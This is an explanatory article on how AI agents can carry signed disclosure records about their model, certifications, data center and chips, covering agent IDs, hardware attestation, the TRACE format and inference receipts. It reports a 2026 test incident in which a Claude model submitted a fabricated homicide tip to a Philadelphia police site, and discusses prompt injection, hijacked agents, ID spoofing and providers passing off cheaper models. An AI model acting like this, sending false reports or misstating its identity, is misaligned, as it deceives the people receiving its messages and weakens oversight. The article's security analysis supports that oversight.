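# How AI agents can prove which model, certifications, data center and chips stand behind them

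## What an agent can say about itself and why others need proof

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, such as by browsing websites, filling in forms, sending messages or placing orders. It consists of a trained model and the software, instructions and memory around that model. The organisation or person that runs the agent for its users is its deployer. An agent that deals with strangers can carry a disclosure record, a structured file that states which model powers it, which certifications it holds, and which data center and chips it runs on. Security engineers use the term relying party for whoever has to decide whether to believe the file, such as a shop, a bank or another agent.

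Anyone can write a file that makes claims about an agent, so engineers use methods older than AI agents to make those claims credible. One is the digital signature, which web browsers have checked since the 1990s. Another is attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the machine it is in and the software running there. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), a proposal by Chan, Kolt and other researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, developed the idea of giving agents checkable IDs.

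### An order for 40,000 euros

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to keep its factory stocked. The agent sends a supplier's ordering system an order for electric motors worth 40,000 euros, payable in 30 days. The supplier has never dealt with this agent. It can look up the credit rating of the manufacturer named on the order, but the name proves little about who sent the order and nothing about whether the agent was working properly. If the agent misread a stock table, or someone hijacked it, the supplier may ship motors that the manufacturer didn't want.

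The supplier would first like to know which model the agent uses, because models have known weaknesses. Some are easier than others to hijack by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or email that the model treats as instructions. Chan and colleagues point out that a counterparty who knows a system is unusually vulnerable can review its actions or decline to deal with it. Here, the supplier might have someone call the buyer before the truck leaves. The supplier needs to know the exact model version because a deployer can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

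A certification is an assessor's finding that a model, agent, company or data center meets a stated standard. For the supplier it stands in for a safety record that it has no time to compile. Chan and colleagues draw the comparison with aircraft, where a tail number leads to the maintenance and incident history of one particular plane. They also sketch a live version for agents: an auditor reads through an agent's interaction history, finds no sign of prompt injection and adds a certification to its ID. (The auditor then sees everything the agent has been doing, which the manufacturer may well dislike. Running behavioural tests on the agent instead would be one way round that.)

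The data center's location helps determine which country's courts can demand the logs, and its operator's staff have physical access to the machine. The order contains prices that the supplier quotes only to this customer, and the supplier may not want them stored on a server without knowing which country the server is in.

The chips also matter, because on an ordinary server someone with administrator rights can read the agent's memory and alter its instructions during a task. Some processors can isolate a program even from the machine's owner, though researchers have found flaws in some of them. A supplier that knows which chip the agent runs on can judge how hard it would have been for an insider to change an order for ten motors to a hundred.

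A small purchase, such as a box of screws, doesn't justify this trouble. Chan and colleagues think IDs make most sense where an agent can have a large effect on the world, and their two main examples are making large payments and contacting people.

### What the Philadelphia police could tell

A case of the second kind occurred at 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved homicides. The tip began, "I may have information regarding this case," and the writer claimed to have seen someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. But the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

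Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then performed them. The model's instructions ruled out logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but Anthropic acknowledged that they did not rule out sending a form, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. In the false tip, the model asked the police to get in touch but left the contact field blank.

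The tip the police received did not identify its sender. The form's fields for a name and contact details were optional and had been left empty. A web server normally also sees a visitor's network address and browser name, but any program can send a false browser name, and an address often leads only to an internet provider or a cloud company. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether a filter detected signs of machine-written text or just the empty fields.

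Anthropic came across the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to the timeline in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police had been unaware until then, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Once they knew what to look for, they found the tip in the site's records, 81 days after it arrived. The information that identified the sender came from Anthropic's own test logs.

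Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among behaviours with "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing sample content and had no aim to deceive. The police objected that the fabrication arrived "as though it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide". The form showed neither the model nor its aim, so the aim made no difference to the recipient.

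A disclosure record would have given the police a company to call on July 19, if someone had checked the spam folder, but it would not have stopped the tip. It would also be odd to demand such a record of a tip line, which presumably leaves names optional so that frightened witnesses will write.

The case for some kind of label rests more on how many mistakes agents could make than on this one form. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, calculates in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals how digital agents* that if agents do a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks happens about 100 times a day. Lior also worries that if no person or organisation clearly controls an agent, the people it harms may find nobody to hold liable.

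### Asking the model

Asking an agent which model it is would be the easiest check, but the answer is weak evidence. A language model produces text by predicting likely continuations and has no built-in way to look up its own file name. The name in its answer can come from its training, where the developer may have included examples of the right answer, or from the system prompt, the instructions that the deployer puts before every conversation.

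What an agent says about itself can be wrong, whether it comes from training or the system prompt. Training text includes many conversations with other models, so a model can learn to give another model's name. A deployer who passes off a cheap model as an expensive one can just write the expensive model's name into the system prompt. Someone who has hijacked the agent can make it give any answer.

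In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), Li and colleagues found that seven of the 27 language models they examined, about 26 percent, misrepresented their identity or origin. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the false names came from hallucination, meaning plausible text with no basis, and not from copying the models named. Developers have since had time to train newer models to identify themselves correctly, but that does not help the supplier much, because a different model can be prompted to give the same answer. A wrong answer also does not prove that anyone swapped the model.

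An agent is even less able to answer questions about its data center and chips. Nothing in a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) indicates which building it is running in. The agent can repeat what its instructions contain or what a software tool returns, but the deployer controls both.

Existing labels and documents do not prove which AI system is behind a request. A request to a service can include a string with the AI system's name, but Chan and colleagues note that any attacker could mimic it. An API token, the secret string that a service issues to a program so that it can connect, identifies a user or a device, and only to the service that issued it. A system card, in which a developer describes a system and its test results, covers a whole product, so a supplier can't use it to tell whether the agent placing an order is that product.

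### An ID for one agent

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed an ID that refers to a particular *instance* of an AI system, much as a tail number refers to a particular plane. The ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which can be any information about the agent, such as its system card, its certifications or a link to past incidents. They define an instance as a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, so an instance is roughly one chat session. If the user has the model regenerate a response, a new instance begins.

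The suggested format for the identifier is *system_identifier:instance_identifier*. All instances of a system share the part before the colon, which should change if the deployer replaces the underlying model or fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data).

IDs need to distinguish single instances because two copies of the same product can behave quite differently if one has a user with strange instructions or an attacker has compromised it. In one of their scenarios, adapted here to the motor order, the purchasing agent malfunctions and sends the same order to nine suppliers. Each supplier sees only one order, perhaps a slightly odd one, and can at most block that agent from its own system. If all nine can report the same ID to the deployer, the deployer can see that one agent sent all the orders and shut it down.

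Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define an agent instance as the model and its supporting software as set up for a particular user, with an interaction history, a set of tools and a memory. This definition is wider than a chat session, which is a poor model for an agent that works for months and keeps a memory. They compare an instance to the number that an operating system gives each running program. The manufacturer's purchasing agent and the same product working for a competitor are therefore separate instances.

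They note in a footnote that an instance may share its hardware, since one machine can process requests from several instances in a single batch. A chip's signature can therefore cover the machine and its software without identifying the manufacturer's agent, so something else has to link that agent's order to that machine.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish IDs from what they call identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person. Identity binding would help the supplier work out whom to sue over an unpaid bill. A supplier can have good evidence of which legal person is linked to an agent but none about its model, certifications, data center or chips, or the reverse.

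### Verifiable and accurate

In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues give four conditions for trusting that an ID describes the agent in question. For the supplier they come to this:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The author named in it really is its author.
3. It belongs to the instance that sent the order.
4. The supplier trusts the author.

They hold that all four are necessary but not sufficient, even together. They also describe three attacks. In *tampering*, an attacker alters the record in transit, for example by changing the data center's location. Encrypted web connections (TLS, the protocol behind "https" in a web address) already protect against that. In *ID spoofing*, the attacker writes a record from scratch and passes it off as the deployer's. A digital signature exposes the forgery because the attacker lacks the deployer's key.

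In *instance spoofing*, an attacker copies a genuine record, with its genuine signature, and attaches it to a different agent. Every check on the record itself still succeeds. The defence is to bind the record to the particular outputs of the agent it describes. Chan and colleagues suggest using C2PA, a standard for attaching verifiable statements of origin to content. They acknowledge that an owner could still lend out an ID on purpose.

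Whether the supplier should trust the author is a social question, and they leave it aside.

An ID system that withstands the three attacks counts as *verifiable* in their terms, but a verifiable ID can still be wrong. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of its model GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original launch. A correctly signed link to that card would have led the reader to a description of an older model. In the motor order, the same problem would arise if the deployer upgraded the agent's model on Monday and kept attaching Friday's record. The signature would be valid, and the record would be unaltered and belong to the right agent, but it would name the wrong model. No attack would have taken place, and a deployer that was lying would produce the same file.

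IDs that people trust but can't verify may be worse than no IDs. An attacker's agent could pose as someone else's agent while sending spam or breaking into systems, and the innocent owner would have to explain the ID system's flaws to an investigator. For this reason, Chan and colleagues say an ID should probably never be the only evidence in an investigation.

Much of a record therefore rests on the deployer's word. Attestation can reduce this reliance because a chip can sign a statement of which software it loaded, even if the deployer forgot to update a file. Attestation uses a few tools, most of them from cryptography.

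### Digests, signatures and certificates

A *digest*, also called a hash, is a short fingerprint of a file or message. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any input into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing even one letter of the input produces a very different digest. For example, the digest of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest, so 64 characters are enough to identify one exact version of a large model's weights, which can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

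A *public-key signature* uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key and keeps it secret, and anyone can check the result with the public key. RSA, one of the oldest schemes, works even with tiny numbers. Take the primes 3 and 11, which multiply to 33. Let the public key be the pair (33, 3) and the private key 7. (The 3 and the 7 fit together because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.)

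Suppose the digest of the motor order is 4. The signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The supplier cubes 16 to get 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the digest. If someone changes the order on the way so that its digest is 5, the supplier still gets 4 from the signature, so the two don't match and the check fails. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use a number with 617 digits or more instead of 33, and nobody has a practical way to split a number that size if its primes are well chosen.

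The check shows that the holder of a certain private key signed the order, but not who that holder is. *Certificates* fill this gap. They are signed files that link a public key to a name or a property. The supplier's software comes with a small set of trusted root keys. Say the owner of one root key has signed a certificate for a regional authority, the regional authority has signed one for the deployer, and the deployer has signed the disclosure record. The supplier's software checks the record with the deployer's public key, the deployer's certificate with the regional authority's public key, and the regional authority's certificate with the root key. These links form a *certificate chain*, which is valid if every signature checks out, no certificate has expired and no issuer has withdrawn one. Chip makers maintain similar chains, from a company root key down to a key inside a single processor.

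A certificate is a file about a cryptographic key, whereas a certification is an assessor's judgment, which the assessor can publish as a signed file.

### Getting a machine to sign for its software

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can attest to that program. If the purchasing agent's software runs in a TEE on a chip that encrypts the protected memory, a technician with full administrator rights who copies that memory gets only unreadable data.

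Isolation is worth little if the wrong program is inside. The hardware therefore computes a digest of the software as the software loads, and this digest is the *measurement*. When several components load one after another, some hardware folds each of them into a running value:

*new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))*

Here H is the digest function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. A component that loads late cannot erase the trace of an earlier one, because it can only add to the value, not reset it, while the machine is running. If an employee adds a line to the agent's start-up script that copies every order to a private mailbox, and the script is among the measured files, the measurement no longer equals the *reference value*. This is the measurement that the approved software should produce, and the software's publisher makes it available for comparison.

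The signature on an attestation stays valid over time, so the employee could save an attestation from before the change and present it afterwards. To prevent this, the checker first sends a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an old attestation will not contain the right one by chance.

### Who checks the evidence

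RFC 9334 (2023), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, defines common terms for the roles in this process. The *attester* is the machine that produces signed evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence's certificate chain and nonce, compares the measurement with the reference values, and issues an attestation result. The *relying party* uses its own rules to decide what to do with the result. In the motor order, the attester is the server on which the agent runs, and the relying party is the supplier. The verifier could be a service run by the chip maker, a cloud company or an independent firm.

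RFC 9334 describes two main ways to have a server's evidence checked. In the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier ahead of time, gets a result back and shows that result to the supplier, as a traveller shows a passport. In the *background-check model*, the server gives the evidence to the supplier, who passes it to the verifier and waits for an answer. The passport model saves the supplier from contacting the verifier on every order, but the machine may have changed since the result was issued. The background-check model gives a fresher result, but it takes time and can let the verifier learn which supplier is dealing with which machine.

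One organisation may hold several roles at once, and the supplier has to watch for that. If the deployer also runs the verifier, a supplier that accepts an attestation result is still relying on the deployer's word. The supplier can act as its own verifier instead, but then it needs to get the chip maker's root key and the right reference values from someone it trusts.

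## Deciding what to disclose and recording it

A deployer that wants its agent to carry a disclosure record first has to decide whether the record describes a model, a version of the agent, one session or a single message. The facts behind the motor order change at different speeds. The model may stay the same for months while the deployer edits the agent's instructions every week. The session may move to another server overnight, and the order is placed only once. A record that covers only the model leaves out the agent's instructions. A full record for every message is the most exact, but most of it would repeat the previous one.

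### When a record has to change

Chan and colleagues consider several cases in which a deployer must choose whether to keep an ID or issue a new one. They tentatively suggest keeping the old ID when a user reopens a saved session, because the session's earlier context and incidents still help explain how the agent behaves.

Regenerated answers are harder. Suppose the manufacturer's buyer gets a proposal for ten motors, asks the agent to try again and gets one for twelve. If the buyer continues both conversations, they become two branches with a common past. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor. They reason that the branches don't affect each other unless they interact or change something they share. In purchasing, the branches usually share a budget, and a supplier that receives both orders would want to know that they came from one conversation.

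A fine-tuned system's identifier should link to the original system's. If the deployer trains the purchasing agent's model on a year of old orders, the original model's safety test results may no longer apply to it. The supplier might also want to know what was in those orders, but Chan and colleagues think disclosing training data needs a stronger justification because users expect privacy.

Someone can also build a *composite* out of several instances, such as one that reads stock tables and one that negotiates. The parts can keep running separately, so the composite needs its own ID with links to theirs. A deployer can issue that ID only if it runs the software that joins the parts. If the manufacturer connects two hosted agents on its own computers, neither deployer can tell, and only the manufacturer can write an accurate record of the composite.

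Agents also start other agents. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent creates sub-agents at several AI companies and has them make scam phone calls, and the police trace the calls to one user by following the links between IDs. In the motor order, the purchasing agent might hand the price negotiation to a sub-agent that uses a cheaper model. A record that describes only the parent would be true but would mislead the supplier about which model wrote the messages, so the sub-agent needs its own record.

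Users can break these links by copying the text of an old session into a new one. A deployer could look for such copies by comparing its customers' inputs, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high.

More can change between versions of an agent than the model and its instructions. The *Agent Manifest SDK* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes a tool that ties ten items to one signed file, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the documents the agent consults, the rules it has to follow and the approvals that people gave. Memory is difficult to record because a purchasing agent's memory changes with every delivery. The tool records an approved state of the memory and requires a new approval after a set time.

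A deployer can avoid repetition by splitting the record. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of separate signed records for the training data, the weights, the deployment and each output, with an optional record for a quantized copy, in which each weight takes up fewer bits. Each record refers to the one before it, so the part sent with a message can be short. A supplier that wants to know more can follow the references back.

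### What a TRACE record contains

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open format for recording what an agent ran, which rules it ran under and which tools it used. OPAQUE, which sells software for running AI inside TEEs, contributed the format to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, two months after it was first presented (OPAQUE, 2026).

The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, lists AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body in Abu Dhabi, as developers alongside OPAQUE. The institute's announcement, TII (2026), describes Microsoft as a supporter and the other four as founding collaborators. The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of organisations using it may be much smaller.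 It is unclear who hosts the technical work. The Linux Foundation named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as the host in its announcement, but Infosecurity Magazine corrected its article after learning that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the group.

The project's page, PyPI's *TRACE*, includes a sample record for a payments agent. The table goes through it field by field.

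| Field | Content in the sample | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| eat_profile | The format and its version | Anyone who reads the record |
| iat | Time of issue | The signing machine, if its clock is right |
| subject | The agent's name | The organisation that assigned the name |
| model | Developer, model name, version, weights digest | Whoever runs the model |
| runtime | Processor platform, measurement, a web address | The chip, by signing |
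| policy | Digest of the rules, their version, whether software enforces them | The deployer for the rules, the measured software for enforcement |
| data_class | "confidential" | Whoever classified the data |
| tool_transcript | Digest of the log of tool calls, number of calls | The deployer for the whole log, each tool's operator for its own calls |
| build_provenance | The service that built the software, a grade for the build process, a digest | The build service |
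| appraisal | The verifier's verdict, "affirming" | The verifier |
| transparency | Link to an entry in a public registry | Anyone who looks up the entry |
| cnf | A public key | The holder of the private key, by signing |

Judging by its name, the field next to the chip's measurement should hold a web address for the reference values. In the sample, the address leads instead to an AMD service that supplies certificates for chips. AMD can vouch for its chip but can't know which measurement the deployer's software should produce, so the supplier would have to get that value from the software's publisher.

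The dates in the sample don't match either. The time of issue, given in seconds since 1970, is June 23, 2025, but the registry link contains the date June 23, 2026, and the model version, "20251001", looks like a date in October 2025. This is presumably a mistake in an invented example. A record with such a mistake would still pass a signature check, so the supplier's software should also compare the dates.

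The accuracy of some other fields depends on the people who fill them in, since no instrument can measure whether an order is "confidential". The digest of the tool log lets an auditor detect later changes to the log, but a call that bypassed the logging software would be missing from both the log and the digest. Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence can show that a workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. For example, a TRACE record could be accurate even if the agent ordered the wrong motors.

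### The weights digest of a closed model

According to the project's page, "Each field is independently verifiable", with no need to contact the issuer. That claim is hardest to support for the model field, because the sample contains a weights digest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic does not publish that model's weights.

The supplier could check an open-weight model's digest by downloading the files, computing their digest and comparing the two, but it can't download Claude's weights. If the agent's own server reaches Claude over the internet, as most customers' software does, it can't compute the digest either, because the weights stay on the machines that run the model. The measurement in the same record would then cover the program that sends requests to Claude, but not Claude itself. The digest would have to come from Anthropic or a cloud company that hosts the model, and the supplier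 couldn't tell if the deployer had made it up.

The same project has a more careful rule in its other format, Agent Manifest. According to the SDK's PyPI page, a manifest should include a digest if the model runs locally and only a version if it runs behind an API. The page's sample lists the same Claude model and version as the TRACE sample, but no digest.

The record can be used to check only who signed a field and whether it has changed since. If a model's weights are closed, an outsider can't tell from the record whether their digest was correct when it was signed.

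A developer could narrow the gap without publishing its weights. Under Sharif's proposal, it would sign a digest for each release, and the supplier could compare that digest with the one in the agent's record. This would stop a deployer from inventing a digest. It would also help reveal when the weights had changed but the model's name had not, if the machines running the model report the digest correctly. The supplier would still have to trust the developer about which weights were loaded.

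Open weights don't prove which model ran. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models, points out that a customer who requests a particular open model might get a quantized version instead of the published weights. OPAQUE argues that a company running the model itself has a similar problem, because holding the weights and controlling the servers doesn't prove to others that the approved model ran unmodified.

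### Four formats compared

The platform in the TRACE sample, "amd-sev-snp", is AMD's technology for encrypting the memory of virtual machines. Data centers in many countries have servers with this technology, but TRACE v0.1 has no field for the data center or for certifications. The verifier's appraisal is a judgment on the machine's evidence, not a certification. For version 0.2, the June 2026 package lists one more hardware platform, a general category for GPUs (the processors that do most of the computation for large models), but no data center field. TRACE uses an envelope from an existing internet standard, RFC 9711, which defines optional fields for a device's coordinates and the certifications it has received. TRACE's maintainers could adopt both.

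Two of the other formats are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and which lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. One is Sharif's, and the other is from *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which defines a signed log of a whole session, including prompts, tool calls and the model's visible reasoning.

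| Format | Status | Model | Certification | Data center | Chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE v0.1 | Developer preview, June 2026 | Name, version, weights digest | No field | No field | Platform and measurement |
| Agent Manifest SDK | Early release of a v0.1 format | Version, or digest if local | No field | No field | Platform, in an attached attestation |
| Sharif | Draft, expiry date October 2, 2026 | Name, version, weights digest | No field | No field | Platform and attestation |
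| Birkholz and colleagues | Draft (version 00), expiry date August 29, 2026 | Model version | No main field; extra fields allowed | No main field; extra fields allowed | None of its own; the log can go inside attestation evidence |

The sample deployment in Sharif's draft is named "deploy-gpt4t-us-east-001", which suggests a data center in the eastern United States. But the deployer chooses that name and could keep it after moving the machine to another continent.

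Other files help agents find one another. AGNTCY's *Agent Manifest* requires a unique name, a version and a plain-language description of what the agent can do, but the owner's name is optional. The agent card in the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks, serves a similar purpose. A supplier can use such a file to learn that a purchasing agent exists and how to contact it, but the file is a poor source of information about the chip the agent runs on.

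No authority has settled which fields a record should have. At a conference in 2026, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, said a call for input on agent identity had drawn around 650 emailed responses. The agency was still looking for baseline requirements, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. For now, a deployer that wants to disclose the model, certifications, data center and chips has to add at least two of them itself.

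### What to leave out

Some recipients of a record may use it for more than checking the agent. Chan and colleagues compare the danger to web cookies, because companies that deal with the same agent can note its ID each time and pool what they know. An agent that works for months may reveal a great deal about its user this way. The researchers worry that advertisers would then try to steer particular agents towards their products, and that political groups would try to influence how the users vote.

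For the manufacturer, the more likely loss is money. If nine motor suppliers see the same identifier and share information, they can work out how many motors the factory needs and who else is quoting. The deployer could give the agent a different random identifier for each supplier and keep a private table that links them. Suppliers could still report a malfunctioning agent, and the deployer could see that all nine reports concern the same agent. The deployer would need to protect the table, since Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could steal such a database and governments could demand it.

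Changing the identifier does not help if the rest of the record is distinctive. If only this manufacturer uses a certain file of purchasing rules, the digest of that file identifies the manufacturer just as its name would. The same goes for a public key that the agent uses with everyone.

An agent that discloses nothing may still be identifiable. Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions* (2026) reports that Arkose Labs, a security company, sells websites its own identifier, which tracks an agent even when the agent changes networks or software versions. Arkose says personal agents identify themselves less than 3 percent of the time, though a low figure helps it sell its product.

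The model's exact version is useful to an attacker for the same reason it is useful to the supplier. Someone who knows a prompt injection that works on one version can search for agents that disclose that version. Keeping the version secret helps only a little, because an attacker can try several injections or guess the model from its answers. A sensible compromise is to disclose the version only to counterparties that have identified themselves. It is reasonable for an agent to tell a supplier that is about to ship 40,000 euros' worth of motors, but not an anonymous website.

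Disclosure can also reveal trade secrets. The purchasing agent's instructions may contain the highest price it can accept, and a supplier that learned the figure would quote just below it. Even the number of tool calls could hint at how many competitors the agent has asked. A full log of the kind Birkholz and colleagues define contains all of this and possibly personal data. They recommend restricting access to such logs and keeping them for at least 12 months. It makes more sense for the deployer to keep the log in case of a dispute than to attach it to the order.

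### Revealing one field at a time

*Selective disclosure* means showing some fields of a signed record and hiding others, while still letting the recipient check the signature. The simplest method replaces a hidden value with its digest. One draft submitted to the IETF defines a "redaction receipt", which records that someone removed a field before signing and includes the SHA-256 digest of the original value. If the manufacturer later disputes the order, the deployer can reveal the value, and the supplier can check that it matches the digest.

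A plain digest hides a value badly if there are few possible values. Suppose the supplier knows that the price ceiling is a whole number of euros below 100,000. It can compute the digest of every candidate on a laptop in less than a second and see which one matches. The usual remedy is a *salt*, a long random string that the deployer joins to the value first:

*digest = H(salt ‖ value)*

A 128-bit salt prevents the supplier from testing its guesses until the deployer sends it the salt. Each field needs its own salt, or revealing one field would expose the others to guessing.

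A *Merkle tree* does the same for large collections. The deployer computes a digest for each item, then a digest for each pair of digests, and repeats the pairing until only one digest, the root, is left. It signs only the root. To prove that an item belongs to the collection, the deployer reveals that item and the neighbouring digest at each level. Sharif uses this to let a developer show that one document was in the training set without revealing the rest. The sample in the draft has 15 million documents. Since 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, the proof needs at most 24 digests, or 768 bytes. For a record with 16 fields, four digests are enough.

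None of this limits what recipients do with the information afterwards. Chan and colleagues note that anyone who obtains information can pass it on. Hiding a field can also put the deployer at a disadvantage, since a supplier that can't see which model the agent uses may ask for payment in advance.

### The purchasing agent's record

The deployer of the purchasing agent chooses an open-weight model, so that the weights digest refers to files the supplier can download. It splits the record by how often the facts change, and hides the agent's instructions and price ceiling behind salted digests. The names are invented, and dots stand in for the digests:

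```
{
  "agent_version": {
    "deployer": "Example Agents Ltd",
    "agent": "purchasing-agent 3.2",
    "model": "Example-70B, release 2026-09",
    "weights_digest": "sha256:...",
    "certification": "ISO/IEC 42001, Example Agents Ltd",
    "valid_until": "2026-12-05T00:00:00Z"
  },
  "session": {
    "instance": "q7x2-m9fd",
    "data_center": "Example Hosting, Frankfurt, Germany",
    "chip": "AMD processor with SEV-SNP, NVIDIA H100 GPU",
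    "measurement": "sha384:..."
  },
  "message": {
    "order_digest": "sha256:...",
    "issued": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z"
  },
  "withheld": {
    "instructions": "sha256:...",
    "price_ceiling": "sha256:..."
  }
}
```

The agent uses this instance identifier only with this supplier. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, so the entry concerns the deployer and not this particular agent. The first block expires at midnight, and the deployer's software writes a new one each day from the settings in use. If that software fails after an upgrade, the old block can mislead the supplier for at most a day.

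So far the supplier can check two lines without trusting the deployer. It can compute the order digest from the order it received, and it can compare the weights digest with the published files. A match with the published files would show that the digest belongs to Example-70B, but not that Example-70B wrote the order. The supplier still has to trust the deployer about the data center, the chip and the certification.

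## Signing the agent's outputs

The purchasing agent's record names the model Example-70B but doesn't yet connect the motor order to it. The server that runs the model can connect the two with an *inference receipt*, a signed record that ties one request and its answer to a named model and a time.

### A receipt for the motor order

The signature in a receipt covers five values:

*signature = Sign(k, H(request) ‖ H(response) ‖ model ‖ time ‖ nonce)*

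Here k is the signer's private key. As before, H is the digest function and ‖ joins strings. The receipt consists of the five values and the signature.

Suppose the supplier's system sends the agent an offer of ten motors at 4,000 euros each, together with a fresh nonce. The agent's software combines the offer with its instructions and the stock table, and sends all of this to the model server as one request. It passes the nonce along separately. The model answers with an order for ten motors. The server computes both digests, adds the model's name, the time and the nonce, and signs. The record then grows by these lines:

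```
"session": {
  "receipt_key": "ed25519:..."
},
"message": {
  "request_digest": "sha256:...",
  "order_digest": "sha256:...",
  "model": "Example-70B, release 2026-09",
  "issued": "2026-12-04T09:30:00Z",
  "nonce": "...",
  "receipt_signature": "..."
}
```

The supplier computes the digest of the order it received, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and checks that the receipt is recent (two of the proposals below recommend a limit of 300 seconds). It then verifies the signature with the receipt key. It can't check the request digest, because it doesn't see the request, which contains the agent's price ceiling. The deployer keeps the request and can reveal it in a dispute.

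The signer and the checker must also agree on the exact bytes to be signed. If the fields are joined without separators, "release 2026-09" runs into the date that follows it, and two programs may split them differently. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for signing the answers of model APIs, first converts the data to a standard form of JSON. *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) puts each field on its own line, forbids line breaks inside fields, and signs the answer exactly as the server sent it.

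### If a part is missing

Without the response digest, the receipt would show only that the model produced a response at 9:30, and anyone could attach the receipt to an order for a hundred motors.

The request digest shows whether a request was changed before it reached the model. Flores describes an intermediary that can read a request, replaces it with its own text and passes back the model's signed answer. In the motor order, a compromised gateway could change the stock table so that the model orders a hundred motors. The receipt would be valid, but the agent's software could detect that the request digest doesn't match the request it sent. Flores treats a mismatch as a warning rather than grounds for refusal, because companies often add safety instructions to requests on the way.

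The deployer could also have a cheap model write the order, then ask Example-70B to repeat it word for word. The server would issue a genuine receipt, which could not expose the trick while the request stayed hidden. Sharif lists this weakness among the security considerations, since anyone with access to the API can get signed outputs for inputs of their choice, and suggests rate limits and a request digest as remedies. But rate limits hardly help when one receipt is enough, and the digest helps the supplier only if the deployer reveals the request. A receipt therefore shows that a model emitted the text of the order, not that the model decided on it.

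A receipt with no model name would prove only which provider answered. A vague name is little better, so Flores recommends a separate identifier for each fixed set of weights, instead of an alias that the provider can later point at different weights.

The time lets the supplier judge whether the key was still valid when it signed. The nonce stops someone from resending Friday's order and causing a second delivery. The supplier has to choose the nonce, because one chosen by the signer gives no protection against replay, as Tsyrulnikov (2026) points out in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*. If the agent had chosen it, the supplier would learn only that the model produced this order in some exchange, perhaps with another supplier.

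### Who should sign

A receipt can be false because its signer made a mistake or lied. Possible signers differ in what they can observe and in what they would lose by signing a false receipt.

| Signer | What it can observe | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own software | The session, its tool calls, the model name that the API returns | Almost none, since a new key takes a moment to make |
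| The deployer | The same, plus the settings, and the weights files if it runs the model itself | Customers, and perhaps damages if the supplier can find and sue it |
| The model's developer | Request, answer and weights if it serves the model, nothing if someone else does | The trust of all its customers |
| The data center operator | The machine, its location and its network traffic, but usually not which model is running | Hosting contracts and certifications |
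| The chip | The measurement of the software it loaded | None to the chip, though its maker may lose sales if attackers can forge its signatures |

Whoever runs the model is best placed to sign a statement of which model it is, but may also have the strongest motive to lie, because serving a smaller model under a larger one's name saves money. Flores argues that a signature at least gives the customer lasting evidence of what the provider claimed. But the proposal can't detect a false claim, and a provider that doesn't expect to be caught has little to fear from the evidence.

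Guan makes a similarly narrow claim. If the signer is malicious, or the checker trusts the wrong signer, the signature shows only that this party signed. It does not prove which weights ran or that there were no hidden instructions.

No single candidate signer can observe everything in the record. The model server can sign for the model and the answer, the deployer for the agent's version and tool log, and the data center operator for the machine. A chip can sign for the software, including the program that issues the receipts, which makes it harder for the deployer to insert a false name.

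### A key of the agent's own

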